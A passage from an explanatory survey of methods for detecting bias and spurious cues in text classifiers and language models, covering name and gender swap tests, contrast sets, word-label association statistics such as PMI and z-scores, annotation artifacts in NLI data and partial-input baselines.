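- Score deviation is the standard deviation of a comment's scores across all the names, averaged over comments.
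- Score range is a comment's highest score minus its lowest, averaged over comments.
- Label distance compares *A*, the set of comments that count as toxic with the pronoun, with *B*, the set that count as toxic with a given name. It equals 1 − |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|, averaged over names.

An example with three comments, five names and invented toxicity scores shows how these work.

| Comment | Pronoun | Adler | Brandt | Costa | Dunne | Eklund |
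|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I can't stand her | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| She is on the radio again | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Who would vote for her? | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.39 |

"Adler" raises the three scores by 0.06, 0.03 and 0.09, so its score sensitivity is the average, 0.06. The sensitivities for the other names are 0.02, 0, −0.02 and −0.06. All five average to zero, so a separate measure of spread is needed. The standard deviations of the three rows are 0.04, 0.02 and 0.06, so the score deviation is their average, 0.04. The ranges are 0.12, 0.06 and 0.18, so the score range is their average, 0.12.

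If a score of 0.5 or more counts as toxic, only the first comment is toxic with its pronoun. With "Adler" or "Brandt", the third comment also becomes toxic, so the sets of toxic comments with the pronoun and with the name share one comment out of two, and their distance is 0.5. The other three names change no labels. The label distance is the average over the five names, (0.5 + 0.5 + 0 + 0 + 0)/5 = 0.2.

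In the real test, the toxicity model had a score deviation of 0.022 to 0.025, depending on the source of the comments, and a score range of 0.103 to 0.118. A sentiment model had a score deviation of 0.070 to 0.083 and a score range of 0.360 to 0.420. Sentiment scores ran from −1 to 1, a scale twice as long, but the sentiment model was more sensitive even with its figures halved. Names affected both models' scores most in comments on public figures' posts, so the result depends on the kind of text as well as on the model.

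On Reddit comments, some names raised toxicity scores by more than 0.03 on average, and others lowered them by almost 0.02. The average change tended to be higher for names of politicians and actors than for names of musicians and athletes. Part of each change may come from replacing a pronoun with any name, so the differences between names are better evidence than the individual changes.

Small changes in score can still change many labels. The label distance was between 0.10 and 0.40, depending on the toxicity threshold. Prabhakaran and colleagues take this to mean that a name could change the label of roughly 10% to 40% of the comments labelled toxic. Scores changed more in comments that had low toxicity scores to begin with, probably because these contain fewer other signs of toxicity to outweigh the name.

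### Politicians' names in news sentences

Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) applied the method to language models in a much larger study, *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*. They asked models whether a sentence was positive, neutral or negative towards a particular politician. One of their examples is "X has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict", which should get the same answer whoever X is.

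They selected 450 sentences from European news articles, 150 for each label, and wrote a male and a female version of each. They inserted the names of 1,319 politicians, chosen to balance countries and political positions from far left to far right. Seven models classified the sentences in English, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Chinese. Each of the 42 combinations of model and language required 593,550 answers, for a total of nearly 25 million. They set the temperature to zero, which keeps random variation low.

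To measure how much the answers varied, Elbouanani and colleagues used entropy, which is zero when every name gets the same label and grows as the labels become more evenly mixed. The entropy of one sentence is

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*,

where *p* is the share of names that received a given label and the sum runs over the three labels. The inconsistency of a model in a given language is the average of *H* over all the sentences.

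Suppose a model labels three sentences, each tried with the same ten politicians' names, one at a time, and the logarithms are to base 2. In the first sentence it answers "negative" for eight names and "neutral" for two, so the entropy is *H* = −(0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2) = 0.72. In the second it answers "negative" for all ten, so *H* = 0. In the third it answers "positive" for five and "neutral" for five, so *H* = 1. The inconsistency is the average, (0.72 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.57. *H* would be the same if the two exceptions in the first sentence were "positive" instead of "neutral", so finding out which politicians benefit requires comparing their average sentiment.

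All 42 combinations were inconsistent. On average, left, centre-left and centre politicians received more positive labels, and right and far-right politicians received more negative ones. This pattern appeared in every language but was stronger in English, French and Spanish than in Russian, Arabic and Chinese. The exception was Aya-Expanse, a multilingual model, which showed clear differences in those last three languages too. Elbouanani and colleagues suggest this is because its developers relied heavily on training data translated from languages such as English.

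Larger models showed stronger bias. Qwen-72B and Llama 3-70B (the numbers are billions of weights) labelled right-wing and far-right politicians more negatively than Qwen-7B and Llama 3-8B did. In Arabic, of the two Llama models, only the larger had a significant bias against far-right politicians. The larger models were also more accurate at the task, so measuring accuracy on ordinary test sentences would not have revealed the bias.

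Elbouanani and colleagues then replaced each politician's name with a fictional one, which GPT-4 invented to match the politician's gender, birth year and country. Inconsistency fell, and accuracy rose slightly in most cases. The political differences largely disappeared, which is good evidence that they came from what the models had learned about the politicians rather than from the nationality or gender the names suggest.

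Some bias remained with invented names. Women's names averaged 0.03 and men's −0.01, and Russian and other non-Western names scored lower. "Vladimir" was especially common among the invented names with the most negative scores. Gender may also have contributed a little to the original political gap, because 90% of the far-right politicians were men, compared with 75% of the whole list.

### Reputation as context

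A politician's reputation sometimes affects the meaning of a sentence. Prabhakaran and colleagues give the example of "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi", which should have very different sentiment scores. In both, the writer uses the name to express an opinion. In "Hitler arrived in Munich", the name only identifies who arrived, so a classifier that measures the writer's attitude should not label the sentence negative.

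The answer therefore depends on what the label should measure and on the role of the name in the sentence. If a newspaper uses a classifier to check whether its coverage is fair, and the scores are influenced by politicians' reputations, they will show hostility that the journalists did not write. In Elbouanani and colleagues' study, the same sentences had an average score of −0.81 with Adolf Hitler's name, −0.23 with Donald Trump's and 0.12 with that of Jacinda Ardern, the former New Zealand prime minister. Most people would accept −0.81 as an opinion of Hitler, but it does not measure what the sentences say about him.

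The fictional names roughly test whether the models were using politicians' reputations as helpful context. If they were, removing the reputations should have lowered accuracy, but accuracy rose slightly in most cases. This result applies only to the sentences in the study, and Elbouanani and colleagues had tried to exclude sentences that fitted only one politician. A sarcastic or ambiguous sentence might be impossible to interpret without knowing whom it describes.

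### Emergency patients with a different name and gender

When a swap changes both a name and a gender, researchers need further versions of the text to tell which change matters. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) created such versions to test five language models that sorted emergency patients by urgency. The models read short descriptions of each patient's main complaint, vital signs, history and medications, and chose a level from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). The clinical details came from real records of a Boston hospital, which contained no names, so Young and Matthews added first names that matched each patient's gender and race.

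For 9,346 descriptions, they made a second version with the opposite gender and a new first name from the same racial group. They left out 22 others, such as those of pregnancy and prostate complaints, because the swap would make no medical sense. The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the two versions received different urgency levels. The direction ratio is the number of flips in which the woman's version was rated less urgent, divided by the number in which the man's was. A ratio of 1 means that the woman's and man's versions were rated less urgent equally often.

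They also ran a blinded test, which removed the name, gender and age and replaced the remaining gendered pronouns with "they".

| Model | Flip rate | Direction ratio | Blinded flip rate | Blinded direction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 0.5% | 1.22 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.9% | 1.00 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 4.8% | 0.99 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 13.5% | 0.93 |
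| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 63.5% | 0.99 |

Young and Matthews decided in advance to treat a flip rate above 5% as more than random variation, and all five models exceeded it. The blinded results cast doubt on that threshold. Removing name, gender and age should make the two versions of a pair identical, so any remaining flips are probably random. Language models can answer identical input differently even at a temperature of zero. Gemini did so in only 2 of 499 repeated cases, but Young and Matthews did not run this check on the other models. DeepSeek's flip rate barely changed with blinding, which suggests that most of its flips had nothing to do with gender.

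For DeepSeek, the direction ratio is stronger evidence, because random flips should go against women and men equally often. The ratio was 2.15, with about 770 flips against the woman and 360 against the man, and the imbalance vanished in the blinded test. Among chest pain patients, 91 flips went against the woman and 10 against the man. For Gemini, the fall in the flip rate from 11.7% to 0.5% is good evidence that the model used the details that blinding removed.

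For these two models, Young and Matthews also changed the gender and the name separately.

| Change to the description | Gemini flip rate | Gemini ratio | DeepSeek flip rate | DeepSeek ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and name | 11.7% | 1.34 | 12.0% | 2.15 |
| Gender only | 19.2% | 1.00 | 11.0% | 1.57 |
| Name only, same gender and race | 18.5% | 0.82 | 9.9% | 1.02 |
| Gender and name removed, age kept | 18.0% | 0.95 | 12.9% | 1.25 |

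DeepSeek rated women as less urgent even when only the gender word changed, as in "Keisha, 59-year-old male" instead of "Keisha, 59-year-old female". Swapping a name for another of the same gender and race, such as "Keisha" for "Aaliyah", did not shift the ratings in a clear direction. The gender word therefore affects DeepSeek's ratings, and a matching name seems to strengthen the effect.

For Gemini, the disadvantage to women appeared only when both changed. Young and Matthews conclude that the model responds to the combination, but the test setup may be a simpler explanation. They ran Gemini's separate changes through a different online service from the main test and compared the results with the original ratings. Differences between the services could have added random flips, raising all three flip rates and pulling the ratios towards 1.

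They also attribute DeepSeek's ratio of 1.25 in the last row to age, because the ratio fell to 1.00 when they removed age too. But the last row compares each edited description with the original, which still stated the patient's gender, while the fully blinded test compares two edited descriptions. The gender in the original could therefore explain the remaining imbalance.

*When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) reports more reassuring results about names. It tested 11 language models on invented cases involving decisions such as hiring, loans and criminal sentences. Swapping names or other demographic details changed 2.2% of decisions. Changing punctuation or a single synonym changed about 5%, so the demographic swaps had no detectable effect overall. Swapping the source of a claim, for example from a Harvard study to a community college study, changed 5.8%. Most of the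 decisions had only a few possible answers, and a small bias is less likely to change a choice between "interview" and "do not interview" than a rating on a five-point scale.

### What a first name signals

Testers often use first names to represent gender or race, but names are imprecise signals of both. Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) review the evidence in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*. Nicola and Andrea are usually boys' names in Italy and girls' names in Germany. Many Chinese names lose their gender associations when people write them in the Latin alphabet. Names also suggest traits a tester may not have intended, such as age, religion or class. In Germany, for example, people associate "Kevin" with lower social status.

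Gautam and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lockhart and colleagues that compared name-based software's guesses about nearly 20,000 authors of academic articles with how those people described themselves. Overall error rates ranged from 4.6% to 86%, depending on the tool. The software misidentified 55% to 75% of people who called themselves Filipino, Black, or Middle Eastern and North African, but fewer than 10% of those who called themselves white, Chinese or Korean.

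These errors matter most when researchers infer the identity of real people. A swap test may involve no real person, and it measures what the classifier associates with a name. A name that most readers think of as Black can be a reasonable test of that association even if many people who have it are not Black. But the result describes the classifier's response to particular names, and extending it to a whole group requires evidence that those names represent the group well.

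Names also differ in how many tokens they take up, and rarer names tend to need more. In the United States, a name's frequency and its number of tokens are both strongly correlated with race, ethnicity and gender. In *Nichelle and Nancy*, An and Rudinger (2023) found that a name's demographic associations and its number of tokens each had a separate effect on the behaviour of models that answer questions about everyday social situations. If a test compares short, common white names with longer, rarer Black names, an effect of length may look like an effect of race.

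Testers can reduce the problem by using many names per group and matching them for frequency and length. They can also swap names within a group as a control, as in the name-only test in *EQUITRIAGE*. If swapping "Keisha" for "Aaliyah" changes the results as much as swapping "Keisha" for "Heather", race is not a good explanation for the change.

### When a swap is invalid

A matched pair is useful only if swapping a word leaves the correct label unchanged, but in real text the rest of the sentence may contain facts that fit only the original name. Elbouanani and colleagues rejected a sentence about Angela Merkel negotiating a coalition with Germany's Social Democrats, because foreign politicians could not do so. They also rejected one that described Christine Lagarde as director of the International Monetary Fund. If a model's answer changes when the name in such a sentence is swapped, the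 model may be reacting to the false statement rather than to the person.

The filter still let some odd sentences through. One recommended that Mussolini and Hitler develop closer ties, which makes no sense when a name is swapped for that of a politician born after the war. A few such sentences out of 450 are unlikely to explain the whole political pattern, but they can add to the measured inconsistency.

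Identity terms raise a different difficulty, because some words have a history as insults. Garg and colleagues point out that "That's so gay" is more likely to be toxic than "That's so straight". Changing "black power" to "white power" turns the slogan of a civil rights movement into a racist one. A classifier should score the two phrases in each pair differently, so a test that requires equal scores would count a correct judgment as bias.

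Swapping an identity term can change whether a comment is toxic, and Garg and colleagues measured the effect of ignoring this. They trained a classifier with a penalty for giving different scores to swapped comments and compared it with an ordinary one. The new classifier missed 83 toxic comments that the ordinary one had caught. In 27 of them, one of the researchers judged that the identity term affected whether the comment was toxic. The new classifier also corrected 20 of the ordinary one's errors, and in none of these did an identity term affect toxicity. To avoid most invalid swaps in testing, they concentrated on short, harmless comments, which leaves out the longer and more hostile texts that a moderation system has to deal with.

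In medical descriptions, too, a different urgency rating after a gender swap is not always a mistake. Even with pregnancy and prostate complaints removed, some illnesses are more common in one sex. *EQUITRIAGE* shows that gender affects some models' ratings, but proving a given rating wrong would require medical evidence about that patient.

A valid swap can also change the text too little to show how much a classifier relies on identity words. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) compares word swaps with freer rewrites by a language model, using the commercial toxicity classifier Perspective. Swaps lowered toxicity scores by 0.08 on average, and rewrites by 0.15. Swapping one religion for another hardly changed the score, perhaps because the classifier scores every mention of religion as similarly toxic.

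### Edits that change the correct label

Researchers can also do the opposite of an identity swap by editing a small part of a review so that its correct label changes. A classifier that uses the meaning of the review will change its prediction, but one that relies on the unedited words may not.

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid online workers to turn positive film reviews into negative ones and vice versa. The workers had to keep each review coherent and change only what was necessary. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" to "one of the wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. The words "sports movie" stayed, since a film's genre does not determine whether a reviewer liked it.

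A simple word-counting classifier trained on 1,707 original reviews correctly labelled 80% of other original reviews but only 51% of the edited ones, about the same as random guessing. BERT did much better, with 87.4% on original reviews and 82.2% on edited ones. The word-counting model had learned to treat "horror" as a sign of a negative review and "romantic" as a sign of a positive one. When Kaushik and colleagues trained it on the original and edited reviews together, these words appeared about equally often with both labels, so they no longer helped predict the label. The model then correctly labelled 83.7% of original reviews and 87.3% of edited ones.

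The edits are not perfectly neutral. When two workers edited the same review, the places they changed overlapped by only 25.5% on average, so there are many ways to reverse an opinion. BERT could also learn to tell edited reviews from originals with 77.3% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from unusual wording rather than from reliance on words such as "horror".

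The method gives a clearer result in natural language inference, where workers could edit one sentence and leave the other unchanged. The task is to compare two sentences, but a classifier that saw only the second labelled 69% of the original pairs correctly. When workers edited the first sentence to change the correct label, the classifier's accuracy fell to 15.4%. A drop was inevitable because the sentence it saw had not changed. BERT, which saw both sentences, fell from 90.4% to 54.3%, so it may have been relying partly on the second sentence as well.

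In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts, usually the dataset's creators, edit test examples to make contrast sets. A contrast set is a small group of texts that are very similar to an original test example but usually have a different correct label. The experts wrote the edits without checking which ones a model got wrong, to avoid tailoring the set to one model's mistakes. The paper measures contrast consistency, the share of sets in which a model labels the original and every edited version correctly.

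On all ten datasets tested, models did worse on contrast sets, which are edited versions of test examples, than on the original tests. On film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% to 84.2%, and it labelled both versions correctly in 77.8% of pairs. The two error rates, 6.2% and 15.8%, add up to almost exactly the 22.2% of pairs with an error, so BERT almost never got both versions wrong. In nearly every failed pair, it gave the same label to two reviews with opposite opinions. People scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited versions, so the edited reviews were not simply harder.

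A contrast set can show that a classifier missed a change in meaning, but not which cue caused the error. If the classifier still labels a horror review negative after an editor has made it positive, the cause may be the word "horror" or any other word the editor left in place.

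## Statistics of the training data

Swapping or editing a word only helps if a tester already suspects that word. Counting how often words occur with each label can identify words to test before anyone trains a classifier, because a classifier could learn to rely on a word that occurs mostly with one label. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (2024) reports examples from datasets of true and false claims. Claims with words such as "vaccines", "pfizer" or "michigan" were consistently labeled false, and those with "marijuana" or "terrorism" were always labeled true. A classifier could score well on such data by learning which topics occur with which label.

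### Three measures of association

Suppose a collection has 1,000 hotel reviews, half of them negative, and 100 of the reviews contain the word "parking" (invented numbers).

| | Negative | Positive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With "parking" | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Without "parking" | 420 | 480 | 900 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated:

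PMI(word, label) = log [*p*(word, label) / (*p*(word) × *p*(label))].

"Parking" and the negative label occur together in 8% of reviews. If they were unrelated, the figure would be about 10% × 50% = 5%. The pointwise mutual information (PMI), which is zero when there is no association, is therefore ln(0.08/0.05) = 0.47.

The odds ratio is the odds of a label when a word is present divided by the odds when it is absent. A ratio of 1 means the word and the label are not associated. The odds that a review is negative are 80/20 = 4 with "parking" and 420/480 = 0.875 without it, so the odds ratio is 4/0.875, or about 4.6.

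Neither number measures how much evidence there is. If "parking" occurred in only five reviews, four of them negative, the PMI would still be 0.47 and the odds ratio would be about 4, although four out of five could easily be chance. Ranking words by PMI therefore requires a separate way to handle rare words. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) adds 100 to the counts, which pulls the scores of rare words towards zero.

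Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a statistic that takes account of both the strength of an association and the number of examples:

*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*).

Here *n* is the number of texts that contain the word, *p̂* is the share of them that have the label, and *p*₀ is the share expected if the word and the label were independent. For "parking", *z* is (0.8 − 0.5)/√(0.25/100) = 6. With the same share but only five reviews, *z* would be 1.3. In a larger collection, a common word would also have a *z* of 6 if 5,300 of the 10,000 reviews containing it were negative, although its PMI would be only 0.06.

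Gardner and colleagues calculated *z* for all 28,000 words in SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference. SNLI has three labels, so *p*₀ is one third. Because they ran so many tests, they set a strict threshold, a *z* of about 5. A word that occurs 100 times exceeds this threshold if 57% of its examples have the same label, while a word that occurs 10,000 times needs only 36%. "Nobody", which occurs almost only in contradictions, has a *z* of about 68. Many words with much weaker associations also exceeded the threshold, including "for" and "to", which had the highest scores for the neutral label.

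### The competency argument

The *z*-statistic tests for departures from what Gardner and colleagues call a competency problem, a task in which no single word by itself makes any label more likely than another. They argue that tasks that require language understanding should be competency problems, because the meaning of a text depends on how its words combine. Negation, sarcasm or metaphor can reverse what almost any word contributes. On this view, every word that predicts a label by itself is an artifact, a pattern that lets a model score well without understanding the text.

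The argument is persuasive for natural language inference, where the label describes a relation between two sentences, so the word "cat" in one of them should not reveal whether they contradict each other. The argument is harder to accept for sentiment classification, because "amazing" usually expresses approval.

Eisenstein illustrates this objection with the sentence "the pizza was amazing". Both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with positive reviews, and their *z*-statistics could be identical. But replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses the sentiment, while replacing "pizza" does not. Eisenstein recommends concentrating on words like "pizza", which correlate with a label but can be changed without changing it.

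Gardner and colleagues anticipate this objection. They accept that "amazing" is more common in positive reviews and that using it helps classify reviews accurately. But they argue that the word is a distraction when the goal is to build or test a machine that understands how people express sentiment, because a competent reader would not judge a review by one word. This limits the scope of their argument, since a high *z* for "amazing" should worry a researcher who wants to claim that a model understands reviews, but gives a company that sorts customer reviews little reason for concern.

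Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that removing such correlations is desirable even for language understanding. Writers leave much of the context unstated, so readers rely on default assumptions, such as that people are happy to receive a gift. These assumptions are sometimes wrong, but a model trained on data without them would have no basis for an interpretation when the text is ambiguous.

### How annotators' habits create artifacts

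SNLI shows how such artifacts arise. Its creators gave paid online workers a photo caption and asked them to write three new sentences, one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. Researchers call the caption the premise and each new sentence a hypothesis.

Gururangan and colleagues found that workers had taken shortcuts. To write a true sentence, they often made the caption vaguer, replacing "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument". To write one that might be true, they added a purpose or a detail, such as "tall" or "sad". For false sentences, they used negation or said that the people in the photo were sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. The word "cat" also became associated with contradiction, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs.

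Some of the annotators' habits may have come from their instructions. The example caption described two dogs running through a field, and the sample answers were "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". "Animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words with the highest PMI for SNLI hypotheses that follow from the caption. Sentence length is also a cue, since half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral and about half of those with five or fewer follow from the caption.

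The association between negation and contradiction is specific to this way of collecting data. According to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), it does not occur in text that people produce under more natural conditions.

Hypotheses written by language models instead of crowd workers show similar patterns. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral almost the same instructions as the workers, along with about a third of SNLI's training captions. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, and 92% of its hypotheses containing "swimming" were contradictions. Mistral often described people sitting on a bench instead.

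Proebsting and Poliak also used PMI to measure associations between words. In SNLI, words for men were associated with "wrestling", "poker" and "cars", while "woman" was associated with "mascara" and "knits". The language models' sentences contained similar stereotypes. Because these associations are between two words, they don't indicate which label a classifier should choose, but a model may still learn them.

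### Why more data makes artifacts easier to detect

Gardner and colleagues use a simple model of annotator bias to show why a larger dataset does not solve the problem. Imagine that a word is equally likely to occur with either of two labels, but that annotators reject a fraction *r* of the examples that pair it with one of them. For every 100 examples with the favoured label, 100(1 − *r*) remain with the other. The favoured label's share is then

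1 / (1 + (1 − *r*)) = 1 / (2 − *r*).

If *r* is 0.1, the share is 52.6% instead of 50%. With 100 examples of the word, the expected *z* is 0.5, which is too small to notice. With 1,000 it is 1.7, and with 10,000 it is 5.3, enough to pass the threshold used for SNLI. Adding data doesn't change the share, because the new examples come from the same biased process, but it reduces the random variation that hid the bias.

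In practice, too, Gardner and colleagues found that far fewer words passed the test in a random 24% of SNLI than in the full collection. Hiring more annotators helps to the extent that their individual habits cancel out, but it does not help with habits they share, such as those they pick up from the same instructions.

### Classifying a sentence pair from one sentence

Word counts can miss cues that are not single words. A partial-input test checks for any usable cue by training a model on only part of each input, which should not be enough to determine the label. If the model does much better than guessing, that part must contain information about the label.

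The usual test for spurious cues in natural language inference data removes the premise, so that the model sees only the hypothesis. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs in the hypotheses. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test hypotheses correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On the two test sets of MNLI, a later collection with more varied texts, it reached 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

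In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the test on ten datasets with a neural network. The network was more accurate than always guessing the most common label on the six datasets in the table, but did no better on the other four.

| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses | Accuracy from hypothesis alone | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
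| SNLI | Written by online workers | 69% | 34% |
| MNLI | Written by online workers | 56% | 35% |
| SPR | Generated from templates | 87% | 65% |
| SciTail | Adapted from science questions | 67% | 60% |
| JOCI | Generated by software | 63% | 57% |
| FN+ | Made by replacing a word in the premise | 61% | 57% |

The reasons differed between datasets. SNLI had many words that gave away the label, such as "Nobody" and "sleeping". FN+ had few, but its word replacements often produced ungrammatical sentences, and the model seems to have learned to treat bad grammar as a sign that the hypothesis did not follow from the premise. Of 50 sampled hypotheses that the model correctly labelled as following, 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of 50 that it correctly labelled as not following.

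On SPR, the partial-input model succeeded partly because ordinary knowledge is enough to judge hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient" or "The campaign was sentient" without a premise. A high score in a partial-input test therefore does not always mean that a dataset is flawed.

The sentences that language models wrote for Proebsting and Poliak were even easier to classify without the captions. BERT's accuracy was 86% to 96% on them, compared with 72% on the workers' sentences. A simpler classifier passed 60% on each language model's sentences using only ten words, while on SNLI ten words hardly helped.

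### Classifying reviews from stop words

Stop words are very common words, such as "and", "of" and "the", that carry little meaning by themselves. In *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks*, Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2022) removed all other words from six datasets, shuffled the stop words and trained BERT on the result. Each dataset had two equally common labels, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

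| Dataset | Task | Stop words only | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Sentiment of business reviews | 77.3% | 97.6% |
| IMDB | Sentiment of film reviews | 68.7% | 94.2% |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 63.1% | 66.9% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | Sentiment of film reviews | 60.5% | 85.2% |
| SST | Sentiment of film reviews | 60.3% | 92.4% |
| Twitter | Positive or negative emotion | 57.8% | 98.4% |

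The BoolQ result is the most worrying, because the full text added less than four points. Some stop words do bear on sentiment, although Liusie and colleagues regard stop words as having no causal link to the labels. Their list, from the widely used programming toolkit NLTK, includes "not", "no" and "too". A customer who writes "not" and "no" a lot may well be complaining, so some of the accuracy probably comes from relevant words.

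### Do classifiers ignore the rest of the text?

Partial-input tests show that a classifier could succeed by using a cue, but one given the full text may use better evidence instead. Liusie and colleagues checked this by training BERT on complete IMDB reviews and then testing it on shuffled stop words alone. It scored 57.7%, compared with 68.7% for the version trained on stop words. Further tests on other film reviews and on tweets suggested that it had only a mild bias towards stop words. A model with the same design but no pretraining had a stronger bias, so pretraining may have made BERT less dependent on these words.

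The evidence from natural language inference is more mixed. Gururangan and colleagues divided SNLI's test set into pairs that their hypothesis-only classifier labelled correctly ("easy") and pairs it got wrong ("hard"). The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. But a model that used only that classifier's cues would have failed on nearly all the hard pairs, so the best model must have learned something more.

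Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, directly tested whether NLI models ignore the premise. They chose 300 SNLI pairs that were likely to contain artifacts and edited each premise to change the correct label. For the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", they changed the premise from the girl walking the ox in a green field to her sitting on its back in the Sahara. A model that ignored the premise would give the same answer both times.

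RoBERTa labelled 76% to 90% of the edited pairs correctly for five of the six possible label changes, but only 42% when the label changed from neutral to implied. The paper's title is therefore too strong, since the model used the premise in most cases but not reliably in all. BERT did worse on the similar edits by Kaushik and colleagues. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the method to more tasks and found that reliance on partial input depends on the task and dataset.

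Gardner and colleagues tested whether the model ALBERT, trained on SNLI, relies on individual words by giving it only a single word as input. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest *z*-statistics to the 50 with the lowest. The high-scoring words raised the model's average probability for the label by 8 to 15 percentage points. As they acknowledge, a one-word input is very unnatural, and the model may treat the same word differently in a sentence.

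Large language models can also exploit leftover cues in these datasets. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) removed all the nouns from inference pairs and measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing remained. For example, if accuracy falls from 90% to 70% and guessing gives 33%, the model keeps (70 − 33)/(90 − 33), or 65%, of its advantage. The models that answered directly kept 36% to 72% on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, whose annotators tried to write hypotheses that would fool strong models. The one model that reasoned before answering, Grok 4.7, kept similar shares on both.

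To rule out the possibility that the models remembered MNLI from pretraining, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built new sentence pairs from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. All eight language models kept more of their advantage on new pairs in MNLI's style than on pairs written to avoid its best-known cues. The pattern reversed when the researchers removed function words, which include "not", instead of nouns. These results are strong evidence that the models can use such cues when the nouns are missing, though they may depend on them less when the sentences are complete.

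### Legitimate cues, unused cues and pretraining

Someone still has to judge which high-scoring words are a problem. *Hate Speech Dataset from a White Supremacy Forum* (2018) ranks words by their PMI with hateful sentences minus their PMI with other sentences. The top of the ranking contains both slurs and names of targeted groups. The score does not separate the two, although a slur is often good evidence of hate and the name of a group is not.

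Legitimate cues can also rank above the ones a tester is looking for. In the CivilComments toxicity data, Ravuru and Srivastava found that the ten words with the highest PMI were all insults. None referred to the eight identity groups marked in the dataset, so a tester who checked only those ten words would have missed identity terms. By contrast, in a set of 25,000 tweets labelled for hate speech, *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) found that PMI and the competency test gave high ranks to "is", "the" and the full stop, which few people would have thought to test.

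A strong correlation may also have no effect on a model. One inference cue had an odds ratio of 10, but neither BERT nor RoBERTa used it.

A model can also bring associations from pretraining that are absent from its labelled data. A name such as "Latoya" may never occur in a set of labelled tweets, so there is nothing to count, but a pretrained model may still associate it with anger. The results of the 2018 emotion competition are weak evidence of this. A large language model that classifies text from a prompt alone has no labelled training set to examine.

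Some developers publish their pretraining text, so researchers can search it for particular passages. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the OLMo models' pretraining text and found text from the premises of 21% of MNLI's pairs and just over 70% of the pairs in ANLI's first two rounds. But most pretraining text has no sentiment or toxicity labels, so researchers must label a sample before they can use it to calculate a word's PMI or *z*-statistic with a label.

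## Experiments that change the training data

Word counts show what a classifier could learn from its training data. Researchers test whether a correlation in the data causes a classifier's errors by changing the data, retraining the classifier and checking whether the errors change. They either weaken an existing correlation or add a new one.

### How "gay" became a sign of toxicity

The best-known experiment that changed the training data is in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017). Early toxicity classifiers gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man", and the researchers looked for the cause in the training data, 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

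Bayes' rule turns these figures into the share of comments with the word that were toxic:

P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) / P("gay").

In the test set, which came from the same collection, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training data had the same share, roughly 58% of the training comments containing the word were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 = 0.576). That is about 370 of 640, so a classifier that labeled all 640 toxic would have been right more often than not.

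The same calculation gives very different results for other identity terms.

| Term | Share of toxic comments with the term | Share of all comments with the term | Estimated share of the term's comments that were toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 24% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
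| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 12% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 3% |

The estimates for the rarest terms are rough because the published percentages are rounded and the counts are tiny. For example, "bisexual" would have occurred in only one or two toxic comments.

### A measure of uneven false alarms

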